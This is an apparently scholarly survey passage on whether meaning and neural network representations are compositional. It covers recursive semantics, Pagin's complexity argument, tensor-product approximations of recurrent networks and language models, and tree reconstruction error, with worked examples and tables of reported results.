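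The meaning of a sentence might be computable from the sentence itself, by a procedure that can inspect the words, without being computable from the meanings of its parts alone. Quotation is an example. Suppose that the meaning of a quotation is the expression between the quotation marks. A procedure that can inspect the words can compute this meaning by removing the marks. But if "sweats" and "perspires" are synonyms, no procedure can compute it from the meaning of the quoted word, because the two words have the same meaning while their quotations have different meanings.

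Pagin and Westerståhl make the distinction precise with their definition of a recursive semantics. It begins with a computable assignment of meanings to the atoms, and for each operation α it has a computable rule r such that

μ(α(e₁, …, eₙ)) = r(μ(e₁), …, μ(eₙ), e₁, …, eₙ).

The equation for a compositional semantics is the same, except that r takes only the meanings of the parts. In a recursive semantics, r also takes the parts themselves, so it can treat synonyms differently, as quotation requires. A recursive semantics therefore need not be compositional, and the halting example shows that a compositional semantics need not be recursive. The definition of a recursive semantics must require r to be computable, because otherwise r could be an arbitrary lookup table for whole expressions, and any assignment of meanings would qualify.

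This matters for Grandy's argument because a hearer who meets a new sentence has access to its words. According to the argument, she has a procedure for working out what the sentence means, but that procedure could use the words as well as their meanings. Pagin and Westerståhl therefore conclude that the arguments from learning and from novelty support computability but not compositionality.

They find the opposite gap in an argument from synonyms. Replacing a word with a synonym seems to preserve the meaning of the sentence in many cases, and we may generalise from these. The generalisation supports the substitution principle, and with it the functional reading, but it is compatible with meanings that no procedure can compute.

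With both kinds of evidence, the composition rule can be computed from the meanings alone, at least in principle. Suppose that a procedure can list the expressions of a language, compute their meanings and tell whether two meanings are the same, and that swapping synonyms never changes the meaning of a whole. The procedure can then combine two given meanings by searching the list for expressions that have them, joining those expressions and computing the meaning of the result. If the grammar doesn't allow the expressions to be joined, the procedure keeps searching. It doesn't matter which expressions it finds, because synonyms would give the same answer. The search may be extremely slow.

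Lappin and Zadrozny regard their theories of ambiguous sentences as systematic but not compositional. "Every girl loves some sport" can mean that each girl loves some sport or other, or that they all love the same sport, and the parts do not determine which. But Lappin and Zadrozny identify the sentence's meaning with the set of its possible interpretations. The parts can determine that set, and if it depends only on their meanings and how they combine, the theory is compositional.

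### Pagin's complexity result

People interpret speech more or less as they hear it, not by searching through a list of English expressions. Pagin and Westerståhl observe that computability in principle cannot explain this, and that there must also be a limit on how much work the hearer has to do. They suggest that this limit may be the real reason to want compositionality, at least when the composition rules are polynomials in the algebraic sense, meaning fixed arrangements of basic operations on meanings. The hearer can then deal with each word and construction as it occurs.

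Peter Pagin's *Compositionality, Computability, and Complexity* (2020) develops this suggestion into a formal result. He takes recursive semantics as the formal counterpart of computable semantics and asks how the time needed to compute a meaning grows with the size of the expression. He models computation as term rewriting, in which fixed rules replace pieces of an expression until no rule applies.

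"Most dogs bark" shows how this works for a compositional semantics. Let r be the composition rule for α, which joins "most" to "dog", and r′ the rule for β, which adds "bark". The first two steps are

μ(β(α(most, dog), bark))

→ r′(μ(α(most, dog)), μ(bark))

→ r′(r(μ(most), μ(dog)), μ(bark)).

Three more steps replace μ(most), μ(dog) and μ(bark) with the meanings of the words, leaving an instruction for combining those three meanings. That makes five steps, one for each word and each operation. An expression with ten words and nine two-part operations would take nineteen. If r and r′ take little computation to carry out, the total work grows in proportion to the length of the expression.

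In a recursive semantics that is not compositional, the rewriting rules have to keep an expression's parts as well as their meanings. Later steps can then break down those parts, form new expressions from them and compute the new expressions' meanings. Pagin shows that when the syntax is unrestricted, noncompositional recursive semantics leads to factorial growth in complexity.

A made-up language shows how a recursive definition can become this expensive. Its expressions are lists of number words, and any word can follow any list. A single word means its number. The meaning of a longer list is the sum of the meanings of all the lists obtained by leaving out one word. "One two" therefore means 2 + 1 = 3, the same as "three". If we add "one" to each, "three one" means 1 + 3 = 4, while "one two one" means 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The substitution principle fails, so the semantics is not compositional.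 Following the definition for a list of ten words means interpreting ten lists of nine words, each of which requires nine lists of eight words, and so on. The result is

10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

single words to look up. For twenty words the number is about 2.4 billion billion.

Pagin concludes that if the syntax is combinatorially unrestricted, a semantics with tractable time complexity is compositional. English syntax is restricted, since not every word can combine with every other, and this reduces the number of cases a hearer could meet. Short sentences reduce it further. Even the slow method needs only 120 look-ups for a list of five number words.

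The conclusion would also be too strong if it applied to every assignment of meanings and every way of computing them. In the list language, one can compute the meaning of a list of n words by adding up the numbers and multiplying the total by 1 × 2 × … × (n − 1). This takes only a few additions and multiplications for a ten-word list, although the semantics is still noncompositional. The earlier computation took an enormous number of steps because it followed the definition literally. Pagin's result is more plausible as a claim about noncompositional semantics in general, where such a shortcut is not guaranteed. It gives a reason to expect a language that people process quickly to be compositional, but fast processing alone does not show that a particular system is compositional.

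### Why ordinary networks satisfy the literal reading

The rule described earlier for "brown dog", which identifies the words from their vectors and reruns the model, satisfies the computability reading on four premises:

1. Someone has specified what the parts are and how they join to form inputs.
2. No two parts have the same vector, so that comparing a given vector with a stored list identifies the part.
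3. The network computes the vector for each input in finitely many steps.
4. The same input always produces the same vector.

The procedure's output is always correct because it is what the network itself produces, and none of the premises is about training. Premise 2 is the most likely to fail, for example when the vector for a clause is the average of its word vectors. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues gives good reason to accept the premise for the last-position vectors of standard language models.

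The procedure contains the whole network and uses the vectors only as labels for words. One might object that this is cheating, but the definition places no limit on what a procedure may contain. When each word has its own vector, the vector identifies the word, so a procedure can compute the same things from the words' meanings as from the words themselves.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, which removes the remaining difference between the two readings. Suppose each vector consists of 1,000 16-bit numbers. There are then 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors, and any rule for combining two of them is a finite table with at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ lines. So if the functional reading holds for such a network, with a fixed number of operations on immediate parts, the computability reading holds too. The functional reading can still fail, because a network that accepts inputs of any length must eventually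 give two different inputs the same vector. Two larger inputs that differ only in which of these they contain may then have different vectors.

Requiring the computation to be fast does not help much either, because a random transformer is as tractable as a trained one. The time a standard transformer takes to process an input grows roughly with the square of the input's length, whatever the weights are.

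### What a testable version has to add

A useful test has to exclude both the lookup table and the rule that reruns the network. A time limit does this poorly, just as it failed to exclude Crypto-English. Looking up a line in a table is fast, and rerunning the network takes about as long as running it the first time.

A limit on size works better against tables. For 1,000 adjectives and 1,000 nouns, a table of all the combinations has a million lines, while a rule that adds a vector for the adjective to one for the noun needs only 2,000 vectors. But the rule that reruns the network has a fixed size however many combinations there are. To exclude it, the limit must also be smaller than the description of the network's weights. (Measures based on description length make the length of the rule part of the score.)

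Restricting the form of the rule, as Zadrozny did with polynomials, can exclude both. If we require addition, or a polynomial of low degree, some sets of vectors will not fit, and we can discover this from combinations we already have. But the choice of form needs some independent reason. A network might combine colours and shapes by a simple rule other than addition, and the test would count against addition without showing that the network lacks a simple rule.

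A test on held-out combinations also needs to restrict how the rule gets its answers, because a rule that reruns the network on each new combination will predict every vector perfectly. Researchers should fit the rule using only the vectors of the training combinations, and fix it before seeing the others. The rule must not contain a copy of the network. A network can fail this test, but a failure shows only that the chosen form of rule, fitted by the chosen method, doesn't predict the held-out vectors, and a different rule might predict them correctly.

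### Syntactic and semantic compositionality

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, makes success on new combinations part of a formal framework. She separates a model's internal structure from the function it implements. A model is syntactically compositional if we can explicitly break it down along a stated grammar into components that we can examine separately, including components for fragments such as "to the park". To be semantically compositional, a model only has to behave as if such a decomposition existed, so an ordinary neural network can qualify even if nobody has found its components.

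Semantic compositionality is closer to the functional reading, since it relies on the existence of a decomposition that we may never see. Zadrozny's recoding illustrates why the existence of a decomposition means little unless something limits what the components can be. Duneau gives the idea practical content by defining compositional generalisation for tasks whose correct answers are compositional relative to some grammar. The "compositional closure" of a set of training examples contains everything that the grammar can build from the parts and rules used in those examples. A model generalises compositionally if giving the correct answers on the training set ensures that it gives them on the whole closure.

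With three colours and three shapes, training on the red circle, the green square and the blue triangle is enough for the closure to contain all nine combinations. This test is demanding, perhaps too demanding for vectors, because three examples aren't enough to determine how much of the red circle's vector comes from "red" and how much from "circle". Duneau's informal definition refers to "some choice" of training set, but if that set already included every combination, there would be nothing left to generalise to. She also assumes that the task itself is compositional, and considers only a fragment of language without idioms, composite nouns or meanings that depend on context.

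Her experiments use DisCoCirc, a framework that builds a component for each word and connects the components according to the grammar of the text. The inputs are simple stories, such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", with questions about them. Duneau compared models built from quantum circuits with models built from neural networks. The two scored within 5 percent of each other on tests of productivity (roughly, longer stories) and synonym substitution. On tests of systematicity, which recombine familiar parts, they differed by at least 10 percent. The neural models were more prone to overfitting.

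All of these models are syntactically compositional by design. An explicit procedure builds the representation of a new story from its components and the grammar, whether or not the answer is right. The difference in scores therefore cannot mean that only one kind of model has a composition rule. A component can learn something that works only in the training stories, and the procedure will carry that error into new ones. Conversely, a network may answer every held-out question correctly while its vectors fit no simple composition rule, so a test of representations has to predict the vectors themselves.

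## Recurrent networks approximated by tensor products

Unlike Duneau's models, ordinary networks are not designed to have parts. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this made them poor models of the mind. The formula "A & B" contains the symbol A, so a machine can infer A by copying that part of the formula. In the simple network they used for contrast, one unit stands for "A & B" and another for "A". Activity in the first unit can cause activity in the second, but the second is not part of the first, and different connections would make "A & B" lead to something unrelated.

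They considered this a serious defect because thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but a network with one unit per thought could easily have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could account for systematicity only by implementing a symbol system. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) call this position implementationalism in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

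### Containing parts and recovering them

Van Gelder replied in 1990 that a representation can have parts without containing them. Formulas have what he called concatenative compositionality, since "A & B" contains A and B. His functional compositionality requires only reliable procedures for combining the parts and getting them back. Gödel's method of numbering formulas is an example. Let A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and encode the string "CAB" by using these numbers as powers of successive primes:

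2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600.

No piece of "600" stands for C, but anyone can factorise 600 and read off the powers.

Despite its name, functional compositionality is closer to the computability reading than to the functional reading, because it requires procedures and not just a function. It is stricter than the computability reading in that the parts must be recoverable from the whole. A procedure can compute that "3 + 4" means 7, but no procedure can recover 3 and 4 from 7 alone, since 2 and 5 also add up to 7.

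Still, many networks meet van Gelder's condition without having learned anything. If different inputs produce different vectors, as they almost always do in standard language models, the input that produced a vector can be found by searching through all inputs up to a given length.

### Recurrent networks as functions

A simple recurrent network reads its input one word at a time, computing each new hidden vector from the current word and the previous hidden vector. The hidden vector after "dogs" therefore varies with the words before it. If we treat hidden vectors as the representations, "dogs" has no single representation to contribute to a sentence, and these networks are not generally compositional. One philosophical analysis avoids this conclusion by defining the representation of an input as a function that specifies how the network is disposed to respond to it. Under that definition,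 simple recurrent networks are formally compositional.

A toy network with a single hidden number h shows why. Suppose that the word a changes h to h/2 + 1, and the word b changes it to h/2 + 3. Starting from 0, b alone gives 3, while b after a gives 3.5. The hidden number for b depends on the context, but the function for b is always the same. Applying the function for a and then the function for b gives

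(h/2 + 1)/2 + 3 = h/4 + 3.5,

which is the function for the sequence ab. The composition rule is to apply one function after the other, and it works for every recurrent network, whatever its weights.

Zadrozny's recoding also replaced meanings with functions, and it too was certain to succeed. The functions here are less artificial because they come from how the network updates its hidden vector, not from a list with an entry for every combination. But the rule ignores grouping. Applying three functions in order gives the same result however we bracket them, so "large horse painting" has the same function on both of its readings. The analysis's conclusion that compositionality does little to explain systematicity is hardly surprising if even untrained networks are compositional in this sense.

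### Nefdt's puzzle about meaningful parts

The toy example takes words as the parts, but a network might divide its input differently. The philosopher Ryan Nefdt sees a puzzle here. He argues that compositionality presupposes meaningful parts, and that we have to identify them to know the meaning of the whole. The designers of a deep network choose its architecture and training method, but training sets the weights, so nobody can say which pieces of the input, or which units inside the network, count as meaningful.

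Nefdt distinguishes compositional processes, states and outcomes. A process is compositional if it builds the whole from its parts. A state is compositional if we can take it apart into meaningful pieces, however it arose. For example, a child may memorise "Rain is falling" as a unit without working out its meaning from the words, even though the sentence divides into meaningful words. Tests on new sentences measure outcomes, and Nefdt argues that they do not show whether the process or the state is compositional.

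Nefdt's partial solution is to train different networks on the same data and look for structure that they share, for instance by removing components and comparing each network's behaviour before and after. However, networks can recover from such damage after a little more training. Nefdt also mentions a more direct approach, which uses the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's tensor products. Researchers propose a set of parts and check whether they can construct the network's vectors from them.

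### Tensor products in small numbers

Sums of word vectors, like averages, ignore word order. Smolensky's solution, published in full in 1990, was to give each position a vector as well. He called the position a role and the word that occupies it a filler. Suppose that the vectors are

dog = (1, 2), house = (3, 1), first = (1, 1), second = (1, −1).

The tensor product of a word vector and a role vector, written with the symbol ⊗, is the grid of all products of an entry from one with an entry from the other. For "dog house" the two grids are

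dog ⊗ first = rows (1, 1) and (2, 2)

house ⊗ second = rows (3, −3) and (1, −1)

and the representation of the phrase is their sum, with rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). For "house dog" the same calculation gives rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two phrases now differ. Adding the word vectors alone would have given (4, 3) for both.

We can find the first word of "dog house" by multiplying each row, entry by entry, by the vector for "first", then adding the results and halving the sum. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together form the vector for "dog". The vector for "second" recovers "house" in the same way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the general version, which requires, for each role, a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role vector. Such vectors exist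 as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Tensor products therefore satisfy van Gelder's condition, although no entry in the grid belongs to "dog" alone. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts not actually present in a representation cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain how a network behaves.

### Digit sequences

Smolensky showed how to design such vectors. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, asked whether ordinary recurrent networks learn them through training. In each network, an encoder turned a sequence of one to six digits into a single vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder produced the output from that vector. In the main task, the decoder had to reproduce the input.

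After training the networks, McCoy and colleagues approximated the encoder's vectors with the formula

M(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ),

where each f is the vector for a digit, each r is the vector for its role, and M is a linear transformation that turns the grid into a vector of the right length. They decided in advance which role each digit had. The fitting procedure then chose the digit vectors, the role vectors and M to bring the results as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors. Finally, they fed the approximated vectors to the original decoder, without any further training, and recorded how often it still gave the correct output. They call this the substitution accuracy.

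They compared six ways of assigning roles. In the sequence 3116, for example, the role of the 6 could be "fourth from the left", "first from the right", both together, or "after a 1 and before nothing". It could also be a position in a tree that groups the digits. In the sixth scheme, every digit has the same role, so the formula ignores order. The table gives substitution accuracies for networks that read and write from left to right, averaged over five networks for each task. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

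| Role of a digit | Copying | Reversing | Interleaving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Position from the right | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Both positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neighbouring digits | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Position in a tree | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Same role for all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

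The low scores show that a scheme can fail the test. The original order is irrelevant in sorting, and the scheme without order does about as well there as the others, so the sorting networks seem to have discarded most of the order information. When networks with tree-shaped encoders and decoders performed copying, the scheme using tree positions scored 0.96 and every other scheme scored less than 0.10.

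None of the six schemes closely approximated the networks that encoded and decoded in both directions. These networks copied 83 percent of sequences correctly, but substitution accuracy never exceeded 0.18. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the networks may use untested roles, a code that is not a tensor product, or no robust code at all. A poor fit is therefore evidence against only the proposed roles.

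A good fit means that a simple rule of a stated form supplies the information the decoder requires. The rule contains no copy of the network. It is also too small to be a lookup table, since it has about 24,000 parameters and the vectors for the 40,000 training sequences contain 2.4 million numbers.

But the tensor product is not the only operation that fits. When McCoy and colleagues instead multiplied the digit and role vectors entry by entry, using vectors of 60 numbers, the accuracy for reversing was still 0.99. Without the transformation M, which was not part of Smolensky's original proposal, accuracy never exceeded 0.001.

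M also makes the rule more flexible than it looks. Because M is linear, we can apply it to each product separately, so the approximation is a sum of one vector for each digit in its role. With positions counted from the left, ten digits and six roles make sixty pairs. McCoy and colleagues used twenty numbers for each digit vector and each role vector, which is enough for M to map each pair to any vector. So the fit tests whether the encoder's vectors are sums over pairs, but not whether the vector for "5 in second place" is built from separate vectors for "5" and "second place".

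Even the weaker claim has consequences that a network could violate. With positions from the left, for example, the vectors must satisfy

v(5, 2, 4) − v(5, 7) + v(8, 7) = v(8, 2, 4).

### Sentence encoders

McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to four networks that encode English sentences as single vectors. These networks have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original vectors and measured how often each classifier gave the same answer for a vector and its approximation.

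For judging sentiment, paraphrase and similarity, giving every word the same role worked about as well as any other scheme. Giving words different roles helped more in a task that asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For the tree-based network SPINN, the classifier gave the same answer for the network's encoding and its approximation 76 percent of the time when roles were tree positions, and 58 percent when all words had the same role. For InferSent, which reads sentences in both directions, agreement was 77 percent with the best schemes and 71 percent when all words had the same role. For Skip-thought, no scheme exceeded 37 percent, close to chance for three possible answers.

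These encoders are somewhat sensitive to word order. If a word's contribution depends only on its position from the left, then "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because each difference leaves only the contribution of "now" in third place. The equation should fail if the contribution depends on position from the right. McCoy and colleagues tested many such equations, and all four encoders fitted the ones for structured roles better than the ones that require ignoring order. The researchers suggest that the vectors mostly record which words are present, with some incomplete information about structure.

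### Roles chosen by a second network

When hand-made role schemes fail, a network can learn better ones. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, trained a second network to assign roles while fitting the tensor products. They studied a recurrent network that translated artificial commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. The recurrent network translated 98.5 percent of the test commands correctly. Substitution accuracy was at most 44 percent with the hand-made schemes and 94.8 percent with learned roles.

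The second network can blend up to 50 roles for each word. When Soulos and colleagues refitted the tensor products with only one role per word, accuracy was still 92.4 percent. They also interpreted some of the roles. One appears only with the word "and", while another marks the last word before "after", where "twice" or "thrice" appears if the command has one. They used the training commands to write an explicit algorithm for assigning the roles, and it matched the second network exactly on 98.7 percent of the test commands.

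Learned roles make a good fit easier to obtain, so a good fit is weaker evidence of compositional structure. A word's role can depend on the rest of the command, and a scheme with a different role for every word in every command would be a lookup table. The limit of 50 roles and the explicit algorithm rule this out here, but a word's contribution still depends more on its surroundings than it would in a scheme that only counts positions.

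Soulos and colleagues also edited the network's vectors. They took the vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the fitted contribution of "opposite", and added that of "around". The decoder then produced the actions for "jump around left". If a replacement changed the roles of other words, they updated those as well. Even after several replacements in a row, the output usually changed as predicted. This partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, since the contribution of "opposite" affected the output even though it was spread across the whole vector. But learned roles produced no good evidence of compositional structure in the four sentence encoders either.

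### Transformers and language models

A transformer produces a vector for every word piece at every layer, so it is less obvious which vector should represent the whole input. Among other approaches, McCoy and colleagues (2026) included transformers for letter sequences whose decoder could see only one vector, which had to encode the whole sequence. Defining each letter's role by its position from both ends of the sequence gave average substitution accuracies of at least 0.97 for every combination of architecture and task. Defining roles by neighbouring letters gave worse results, even though that scheme has 729 possible roles rather than 21, so a larger number of roles does not guarantee a good fit.

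For seven large language models, they used the vector at the full stop, which could contain information about the whole preceding sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then gave the decoder the tensor-product approximation instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect. For sentences with more varied syntax, positions counted from both ends of the sentence gave a better fit than grammatical roles, which suggests that these vectors mainly record word order.

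The approximations sometimes worked better than the real vectors. The decoder reconstructed 71 percent of the complex sentences from the real vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and 96 percent from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the models realise a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the approximation realises it exactly. They favour Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approximate symbol systems without quite implementing them.

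A high substitution accuracy doesn't mean that the approximated vectors are close to the real ones. For recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences, Zhang and McCoy report a substitution accuracy of 99.97 percent, but the tensor products accounted for only about 94 percent of the variation in the vectors. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, they report only that the tensor products accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation, so a large part of those vectors may not fit the rule.

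In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS solve problems in arithmetic, logic, Python and English grammar while they replaced its vectors for the varying part of each problem at every layer. The model still had to produce the answers itself, and with the best roles its average accuracy on each task was within 2.4 percentage points of normal. Those roles, such as "adjective modifying the object", came from the researchers' own analysis of each problem, so the rule starts from a parse that they supply, whereas the model receives only the text. McCoy and colleagues say they are describing the structure of the vectors, not how the model produces them.

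Edits worked here as well. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in the vectors for −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. This kind of edit succeeded 98 percent of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent. Moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject also usually made the model answer as if it had read the altered sentence.

### Pairs left out of the fit

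A network might still have a separate vector for each pair of a word and a role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out of the fitting, by excluding, for example, every list with C in third place, and then applied the fitted rule to lists that contained them. If the vectors were unrelated, the other lists would give no information about the missing pairs, and the best strategy would be to work out which letters were left over and guess their positions. With n missing pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs.

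For nearly all the networks, the approximations clearly beat this baseline when several pairs were new, though some results varied a lot between runs. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and the standard transformers trained to interleave letters. McCoy and colleagues also tested the method on artificial vectors whose construction they knew. It predicted new pairs when the vectors combined words and roles by a rule, but failed when each pair had its own vector.

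They left these pairs out of the fit only, and the networks had been trained on them. A network could therefore pass this test and still handle new combinations badly. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations it was trained on.

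## Tree reconstruction error: fitting a composition rule to representations

The tensor-product experiments tested one form of composition rule, and mostly judged the fit by how well a decoder or classifier performed with it. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* describes a more general procedure. The researcher can choose any rule, then measure the distance between the network's representations and the closest ones the rule can produce. Andreas calls this distance tree reconstruction error (TRE).

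### How the measure works

Each input comes with a tree that shows its parts and how they are grouped. The leaves are primitives, such as "red" or "circle", and each branch point joins two items. The tree for a red circle is ⟨red, circle⟩, and the tree for a red circle next to a blue square is ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩. The researcher has to know these trees already, because the procedure doesn't discover them.

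The researcher then chooses a composition rule, written ∘ here, and a distance δ between representations. Every primitive gets a vector η, unknown at first. The reconstruction f̂ works its way up the tree:

f̂(d) = η(d) if d is a primitive

f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) ∘ f̂(d′)

For the two objects, the rule combines "red" with "circle" and "blue" with "square", and then combines the two results. Let f(x) be the network's own representation of the input x, whose tree is d. An optimiser looks for the primitive vectors that make the sum of the distances between f(x) and f̂(d), over all inputs, as small as possible. With those vectors in place,

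TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(d)),

and the TRE of the whole data set is the average over its inputs.

The rule can have its own parameters, which the optimiser fits along with the vectors. But if every input has a different tree, a rule that acts as a lookup table always gives an error of zero, so Andreas concludes that the researcher has to choose a restricted set of rules in advance.

He also leaves the choice of distance function open, requiring only that the distance be zero when two representations are identical and nonzero otherwise. Two of his experiments break this requirement by using cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This distance is zero whenever the vectors point in the same direction, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as a perfect match.

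### Five free vectors for nine shapes

In the example of three colours and three shapes, an additive rule has three colour vectors and three shape vectors. One of the six is redundant, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. That leaves 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 free vectors to fit nine representations, so there are four independent ways for the network to contradict the rule. Each is an equation that might fail, such as

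v(red, circle) − v(red, square) = v(blue, circle) − v(blue, square).

Suppose that each representation is a single number:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Blue | 6 | 7 | 18 |

Green is always 2 more than red, and blue is 5 more than red except for the triangle, which should be 9. If δ is the squared difference, the sums that fit best are these:

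| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Blue | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The sum for the blue triangle is off by 4, the four inputs that share its colour or shape are off by 2, and the other four are off by 1. With squared differences, the TRE is (16 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 1)/9 = 4. If δ is instead the absolute difference, the best sums match the eight regular inputs exactly and miss the blue triangle by 9, for a TRE of 1. The choice of distance therefore determines which inputs look irregular. With squared differences, the red triangle has a larger error than the red circle, though both are regular, because it shares its shape with the blue triangle.

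Between addition and a lookup table, which tests nothing, there are other rules. If the blue triangle gets a vector of its own, six free vectors have to account for nine representations and three possible contradictions remain. Four well-chosen exceptions remove them all. (Measures based on description length charge for each exception.)

The size of the error is hard to interpret without a comparison. If we multiply all nine numbers by ten, the squared error grows a hundredfold although the pattern is the same. A network that gives every input the same representation has a TRE of zero.

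### Training and generalisation

Andreas used the measure to ask whether networks become more compositional as they learn. In one task, a network received two pictures of digits that illustrated a concept, such as "green with heavy stroke", and had to decide whether a third picture was another example. The network turned the first two pictures into a vector for the concept, and Andreas fitted sums of attribute vectors to these concept vectors. He compared the error of the fit with an estimate of mutual information, which is roughly how much information the vector contains about the pictures. According to a theory by Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky, networks first reduce their mistakes and then compress, discarding information they don't need.

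Over ten training runs, TRE and mutual information rose together and then fell together, with a correlation of 0.70. In the second half of each run, after mutual information had peaked, the correlation was 0.71. This fits the hypothesis that compression produces compositional representations. But both were also low at the start of training, when the network could hardly tell its inputs apart. If compression makes the vectors more alike, TRE may fall partly for that reason.

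The same problem is easier to see in Andreas's communication game. A speaker network saw two objects, each with two attributes, and sent a string of letters to a listener network, which had to reconstruct both objects. A third of the possible pairs never occurred in training. Andreas used the composition rule Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the two vectors to combine and A and B are fitted matrices, because simple addition gives a green square with a blue triangle the same result as a green triangle with a blue square.

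He trained 100 pairs of networks. Languages with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between the reward in training and the reward on new pairs of objects (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to earn less reward (0.57). Many of them were useless because the speaker sent the same message every time, which is very easy to reconstruct and leaves only a small gap because it does equally badly on old and new objects. Both correlations held, at 0.60 and 0.38, when he kept only the pairs that earned more than half the maximum reward on new objects. But a language didn't need a low TRE to generalise well. One with a TRE of 4.30 earned 0.78 in training and 0.61 on new objects, while one with a TRE of 2.96 earned 0.75 and 0.59.

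An and Du later reported a similar relationship for their homomorphism error. They inserted up to 15 meaningless words at random into the training commands. As they added more, accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47 to 42 percent, and the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the error accounted for 73 percent of the variation in average accuracy. When they penalised the error during training, accuracy improved (p = 0.023). It is hard to say what the penalty changed, because their vector for a combination is by definition the average of the vectors for its parts. A network could reduce the squared error just by making all its vectors smaller.

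### Phrases in language models, and human judgements

People agree that "gravy train" has less to do with its parts than "graduate student" does. Andreas checked whether TRE reflects such judgements, using vectors trained on 250 million words of newspaper text. Two-word phrases had their own vectors, and he fitted each as a sum of two vectors, one for each word. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have a lower error (rank correlation −0.34). "Application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" fitted best, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" fitted worst.

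*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, by Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig, is a much larger study, using 823,000 phrases from a corpus of parsed English. It tested four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2), all far smaller than those of 2026. Liu and Neubig ran each model on the phrase and on each of its two parts separately, so the parts' vectors were fixed and only the rule could be fitted. They compared six rules and tested the fitted ones on phrases left out of the fitting.

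In these models, almost any two vectors point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence of an accurate prediction. Liu and Neubig therefore divided the predicted vector's distance from the correct vector by its distance from the vector of a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is no better than chance. The table gives the ratios for representations that average the vectors of all the word pieces in a phrase.

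| Rule | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the left part | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Copy the right part | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Weighted sum plus a constant vector | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Small neural network | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the weighted sum with a constant captures the structure of many phrases. But for the first three models, copying only the right part works nearly as well, probably because the average for the whole phrase covers almost the same words as the average for its right part. The trees branch to the right, so the right part is often much longer than the left, as in "draperies" followed by "could be designed to serve structural purposes". Longer phrases did fit better in these averaged representations, with rank correlations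 above 0.7 for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

The results were similar for the vector at a special marker at the start of the text. For both BERT and RoBERTa, copying the right-hand part was slightly better than the weighted sum with a constant. The DeBERTa results show why the correction for anisotropy is needed. At its marker, the weighted sum with a constant reached a cosine similarity of 0.9997, but the error ratio was 0.94, hardly better than chance.

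To compare the models with people, Liu and Neubig matched idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" and "baker's town". Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The rank correlation between these ratings and the fit of the models' vectors was about zero for several models and highest, at 0.19, for RoBERTa's marker vectors. The same vectors identified the idiom in a matched pair 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. "Advertisement revenue" was among the phrases that fitted RoBERTa's averaged vectors worst, although it is not an idiom.

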